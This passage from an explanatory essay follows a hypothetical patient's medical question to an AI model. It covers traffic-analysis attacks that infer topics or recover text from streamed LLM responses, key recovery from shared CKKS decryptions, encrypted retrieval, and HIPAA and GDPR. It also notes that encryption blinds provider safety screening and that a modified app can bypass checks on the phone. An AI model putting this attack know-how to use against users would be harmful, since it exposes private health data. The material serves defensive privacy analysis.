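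Few of the conversations on a real network concern any one topic. McDonald and Bar Or project that, even if only one conversation in 10,000 is on the target topic, an attacker could find a fifth of the target conversations on 17 models with no false alarms. This projection is fragile. Their figures are consistent with a test set of roughly 2,300 unrelated questions, in which one false alarm would cut precision from 100% to about 10% for an attacker seeking half of the target conversations. Four models show that drop. The test also targeted one narrow question about law, so an attacker looking for any mention of a rare disease might do worse.

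After these tests, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced defenses between August and October 2025, while some other companies declined to. McDonald and Bar Or found that random padding lowered the attack's score on one version of GPT-4o mini from 97.5% to 92.9%. Sending tokens in groups of five lowered it from 98.2% to 94.8% on another version, but removed most of the risk for most models. Inserting fake messages had a similar effect to padding but doubled or tripled the traffic.

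Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) provide direct evidence for medical chats too. In *NetEcho*, they tried to recover whole conversations from medical and legal applications. The attacker first uses the same application like any other customer and records the traffic for many questions. When the victim's traffic arrives, the attacker's software finds the most similar recordings, and a language model drafts answers that fit the observed lengths. A second model guesses the question behind the answer, and the models use each guess to refine the other over several rounds.

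The attack recovered 80% of the medical prompts and 65% of the replies by their measure, which combines matching characters, phrases and meaning. These rates are alarming, although a recovered text can closely resemble the original and still name the wrong disease. The attacker also needs examples similar to the victim's question, and few people would have asked one like the teacher's. Simpler classifiers recognized the topic about 90% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found full defenses in only one of seven common ways to deploy a model.

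In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) sorted traffic from ten open models into six kinds of request, such as summarizing or programming. Their accuracy was 76.7%, compared with 17% for guessing. They ran the models on their own server and used only 60 different prompts, so the result provides little evidence about whether traffic can distinguish questions about one disease from questions about another.

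Protected hardware does not stop this leak if the service streams its answers as usual. Under homomorphic encryption, ciphertexts have a fixed size and the server does the same operations for every token, so an eavesdropper learns little beyond the number of tokens. The teacher can avoid most of the problem on protected hardware by waiting for the complete answer. Her 200 tokens come to about 900 characters, which the server could pad to 4,000 bytes and send in one piece after 4.4 seconds. The delay would still hint at the answer's length unless the server also waited a fixed time before sending.

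### Why decrypted CKKS results can reveal the key

In the earlier CKKS example, the phone encrypted 1.5 as the pair 40,321 and 75,979, and decryption gave 152, or 1.52. Suppose that the phone now sends 1.52 back to the provider. The provider already has the ciphertext, so it knows everything in

40,321·*s* + 75,979 = 152 (mod 100,000)

except the key *s*. The only solution is 13, which is the patient's secret key. With it, the provider can decrypt every question she has encrypted under that key.

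Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio published this attack in 2021 and used it to recover keys from the main open-source CKKS libraries. Real keys are long polynomials, but the equation is just as simple to solve. The attack works because CKKS leaves a small error in its results. An attacker who knew only the exact value, 1.5, would still have to find the error in every coefficient, which is the hard problem that protects the key.

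The standard fix is to add fresh random noise to a decrypted result before sharing it, enough to hide the original error. With a scaling factor of a trillion, noise of around a million changes only the sixth decimal place. Too little noise can still expose the key. In 2024, Qian Guo and colleagues recovered keys when the library had set the noise based on the typical error instead of the worst case.

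The teacher can safely show the finished text to her doctor because it doesn't contain the scores her phone used to choose the words. The risk is greater when a hospital program returns an exact risk score to the provider or includes decrypted values in an error report.

CKKS also offers no guarantee against a malicious server that sends back specially constructed ciphertexts and monitors the phone's response. The phone should therefore not report which ciphertexts decrypted to nonsense.

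### Searching guidelines and records

An assistant may search a collection of documents before it answers, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. *PIR-RAG* (2025) points out that the user normally sends the server either the query or its embedding, which carries nearly the same information. If the teacher's phone sends a search for "porphyria missed meals" in readable form, running the model under encryption afterwards protects very little.

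Private information retrieval lets a phone fetch a document without revealing which one. Suppose that a server has four guidelines, represented by the numbers 7, 2, 9 and 4, and the phone needs the third. It sends the encrypted list 0, 0, 1, 0. The server multiplies each guideline by its encrypted entry and adds the results:

0·7 + 0·2 + 1·9 + 0·4 = 9.

The sum is encrypted, and only the phone can decrypt it to get 9. The server has to process every document each time, because it could skip one only if the request revealed that the document wasn't needed.

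The phone must also find out which document it needs. *PIR-RAG* groups documents by meaning in advance, and the phone fetches a whole group with one encrypted multiplication. *PILLAR* (Nguyen and Trieu, 2026) adds keyword search. The server computes in advance how well each document matches each word, and the phone privately looks up the scores for its own words. The number of lookups is small and fixed, so the count doesn't reveal how the search is going.

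Ranking the documents on the server is much slower. *GoldenRetriever* (2026) reports that selecting the best few matches under homomorphic encryption can take more than 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours) per query, even for modest collections. Its own method instead selects every document whose score exceeds a threshold, so the server doesn't have to compare documents with each other. One version of *PRAG* (2026) approximates the ranking with polynomials in the cloud, and another ranks more precisely by exchanging messages with the user. According to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), large collections and many simultaneous users remain a bottleneck for encrypted search.

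Patient records, unlike public guidelines, also need access control. But if a server can't tell which record a user fetches, it can't check whether that user is allowed to read it. A hospital would have to enforce permissions through the cryptography, for example by encrypting each record so that only authorized staff can decrypt it.

The retrieved text is as revealing as the question, so the phone must encrypt it before sending it to the model. Adding a 3,968-token guideline to the teacher's 128 tokens makes the encrypted input 32 times as long and gives each attention head about a thousand times as many scores to compute. Guidelines can be left unencrypted only if everyone gets the same ones.

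Yaluhin's survey also covers retrieval and finds no design that keeps the process confidential from query to answer. Private search in graphs, which link facts such as a disease, its triggers and its drugs, has received the least attention. A hospital that combines a private search with an encrypted model still has to check what data passes between the two.

### Emergencies and misuse the provider can't see

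The teacher has hardly eaten since her husband moved out. With an ordinary chatbot, a separate program could flag this as a possible crisis, and the provider could show her a helpline or have someone review the conversation. Andreoletti and colleagues' standard allows only the client to read the prompt and the completion, which rules out that kind of review.

The model still processes the patient's words under encryption, so its reply can still include advice to go to hospital. But encryption removes the second check, which matters most when the model makes a mistake. That check is probably more important for the small models that can run under encryption than for the leading models.

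The patient's phone could do part of this work. A small classifier can check the question before encryption and the answer after decryption, and display an emergency number without disclosing anything to anyone else. It can also run immediately, so a patient who has severe pain with confusion or weakness doesn't have to wait almost two hours for an encrypted model to recommend an ambulance. A fixed list of warning signs would miss unusual cases, so the app should state clearly that nobody is monitoring the conversation.

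Checks on the phone work less well against misuse, because a person who wants dangerous instructions can install a modified app. The server could run a classifier on the encrypted question, but the result would be encrypted too, and the user would have to decrypt it and prove that they reported it honestly. Protected hardware makes screening easier because the attested software can refuse a request or send out a single warning flag, and outsiders can inspect the code that decides when to do so. The provider still learns something about the question from each flag. A provider can also reduce the danger by offering only a narrow medical model and limiting the number of questions per account.

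Providers would also fail to detect errors that affect many patients, such as an update that makes a model miss emergencies. Randomized response could restore some of this information. Each phone would report whether its checker raised an alarm, sending the true answer 73% of the time and the opposite answer otherwise, which gives ε = 1. If alarms rose from 2% to 10% of users, the share of phones reporting one would rise from 28% to 32%. With 10,000 phones, the provider would notice that increase, but not a harmful error that affects one patient in a thousand.

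### Keeping a diagnosis secret for decades

Each of the teacher's children has an even chance of inheriting the genetic variant behind her porphyria, so her question could remain sensitive after her death. An attacker can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once someone finds a way to.

In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They didn't name the algorithms. They see no immediate threat to the public and say that the findings don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies now plan to switch their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

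All the protections in this comparison also use ordinary encrypted connections, so an eavesdropper could record the traffic and decrypt it later if the connection's encryption is broken. With protected hardware, this would expose the question. With secret sharing, an eavesdropper who had recorded both connections could decrypt both shares and add them to recover the question. With homomorphic encryption, the question would still be protected by a second layer of encryption, and with noise, only the noised text would be exposed. Many connections already use one of the new standards, ML-KEM. Ryan (2026) writes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that most web servers and browsers support it.

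The security of CKKS relies on Ring-LWE, in which an attacker must find the secret polynomial *s* from pairs (*a*, *b*) that contain small errors. The attacker can treat this as a search for short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. CKKS counts as post-quantum cryptography, like ML-KEM, which relies on a closely related problem, but CKKS isn't one of NIST's standards.

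Five days before the joint statement, Anthropic had published a separate result about lattices. It is a method by which a future quantum computer could attack some versions of Ring-LWE faster than anyone had expected. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of outside cryptographers, gives the running time as roughly

*n*^(poly(*k*)·log *n*),

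where *n* is the number of coefficients in each polynomial and *k* is the lattice's rank, roughly the number of polynomials involved. For the smallest versions of NIST's standards, even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of the cost. The method therefore threatens no current system.

The result may matter more for CKKS than for ML-KEM in the long run. ML-KEM keeps *n* at 256 and gains strength by raising the rank, *k*. CKKS typically has an *n* of 65,536 and a very low rank, and the new method improves on older attacks as *n* grows. CIRG doesn't estimate how much computation an attack on CKKS would take, and the formula alone isn't enough to work it out. The group expects improvements to the attack soon. It also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers and are slightly faster than earlier ones. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*,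 quotes computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who thinks the effect on encryption may depend strongly on whether the extra computation required by a higher rank can be reduced.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that the attack would need astronomical resources and that designers should choose parameters with future advances in mind. Shafi Goldwasser is a leading cryptographer and co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells homomorphic encryption. Larger parameters would make encrypted models even slower. Lattices without the special structure have so far resisted the new method, but they are less efficient, and CKKS needs that structure to pack thousands of numbers into one ciphertext.

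New encryption parameters can't protect ciphertexts that someone has already copied. Differential privacy has an advantage here because its formal guarantee doesn't depend on any unsolved mathematical problem. An ε of 1 will mean the same in 50 years, however powerful computers become.

### HIPAA and encrypted or noised questions

In the United States, the privacy law HIPAA covers hospitals, most doctors, health insurers and their "business associates", the companies that handle identifiable patient data for them. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explains in its cloud computing guidance that a cloud company remains a business associate even if it holds only encrypted patient data and has no key. Encryption keeps data confidential, but it doesn't prevent loss or damage, or guarantee access in an emergency.

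A hospital that sends encrypted questions to a model provider therefore still needs a business associate agreement. The provider must protect the data and report security incidents. The guidance doesn't cover secret sharing, but by the same reasoning the operator of each server would probably count as a business associate. A dealer that only generates random numbers and never receives patient data probably wouldn't.

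Hospitals generally don't have to notify patients of a theft if the stolen data were properly encrypted and the key is safe. HHS ties this exemption to encryption methods that NIST has tested, so it isn't clear whether data encrypted with CKKS qualify.

Noised text falls outside these rules only if it counts as de-identified, and HIPAA offers two ways to qualify. Under the first, called Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifiers, including names, most dates, places smaller than a state, and account numbers. It must also have no knowledge that the remaining details could identify the patient. Random replacement doesn't reliably remove these identifiers, because it leaves some words unchanged. The hospital would have to remove the mention of the island but could keep "porphyria", because diagnoses aren't on the list.

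Under the second route, an expert must determine that the risk of identification is very small, given who will receive the text and what other information they can get. The rule sets no value of ε. In Baroud and colleagues' test, an attacker still identified at least 8% of 500 patients after selective noise was added. An expert might accept that risk for a recipient with no other records, but would be unlikely to accept it for a provider that also has the patient's account details.

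Each copy of the data also has its own legal status. Tahera and colleagues warn that identifiers can reappear in temporary exports, logs and dashboards even when the official dataset meets the rules. So a hospital that adds noise to patients' questions still has to check where its software keeps the originals.

When the teacher writes to a consumer chatbot herself, HIPAA usually doesn't apply, because the company isn't acting for her hospital or insurer. Consumer protection law and some state privacy laws may still cover the data.

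### Pseudonymized data in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives health data special protection and treats pseudonymized data, in which a code replaces the name, as personal data. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether such data are personal for everyone who receives them. The Single Resolution Board, which handles failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors and passed them to the consulting firm Deloitte with codes in place of names. Only the Board could link the codes to people.

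The Court held that such data are personal data for a recipient only if the recipient has means it could reasonably use to identify the person. The comments remained personal data for the Board, which had the key to the codes. The Board's duty to inform people about the recipients of their data depended on its own position when it collected the data, so it couldn't rely on Deloitte's inability to identify those people.

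The case concerned coded comments under the parallel data protection rules for EU institutions. If the same reasoning applies to encryption, a provider without the key could argue that a hospital's ciphertexts aren't personal data in its hands. The hospital would still have to follow the GDPR, including telling patients about the provider. The provider's argument is weaker for noised text, which it can read and compare with other sources. It is weakest for a patient who has an account, because a record that a named person used a porphyria service on a certain day is personal data about her health even if the provider can't decrypt her questions.

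### What health assistants promise

The main consumer assistants protect health chats with ordinary encryption and company policy. ChatGPT Health adds extra encryption, and OpenAI promises not to train its foundation models on these chats, but the question is still readable on the company's servers.

OpenAI's general policy is to remove deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, with exceptions for legal and security reasons and for text it has already de-identified. For several months in 2025, a court order in the New York Times case required OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted.

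OpenAI offers hospitals a separate product, ChatGPT for Healthcare, with a business associate agreement and the option to manage their own encryption keys. A hospital can block access to stored conversations by withdrawing its key. When Anthropic introduced Claude for Healthcare in January 2026, it said that users must choose to connect their health records and that it wouldn't train its models on those records.
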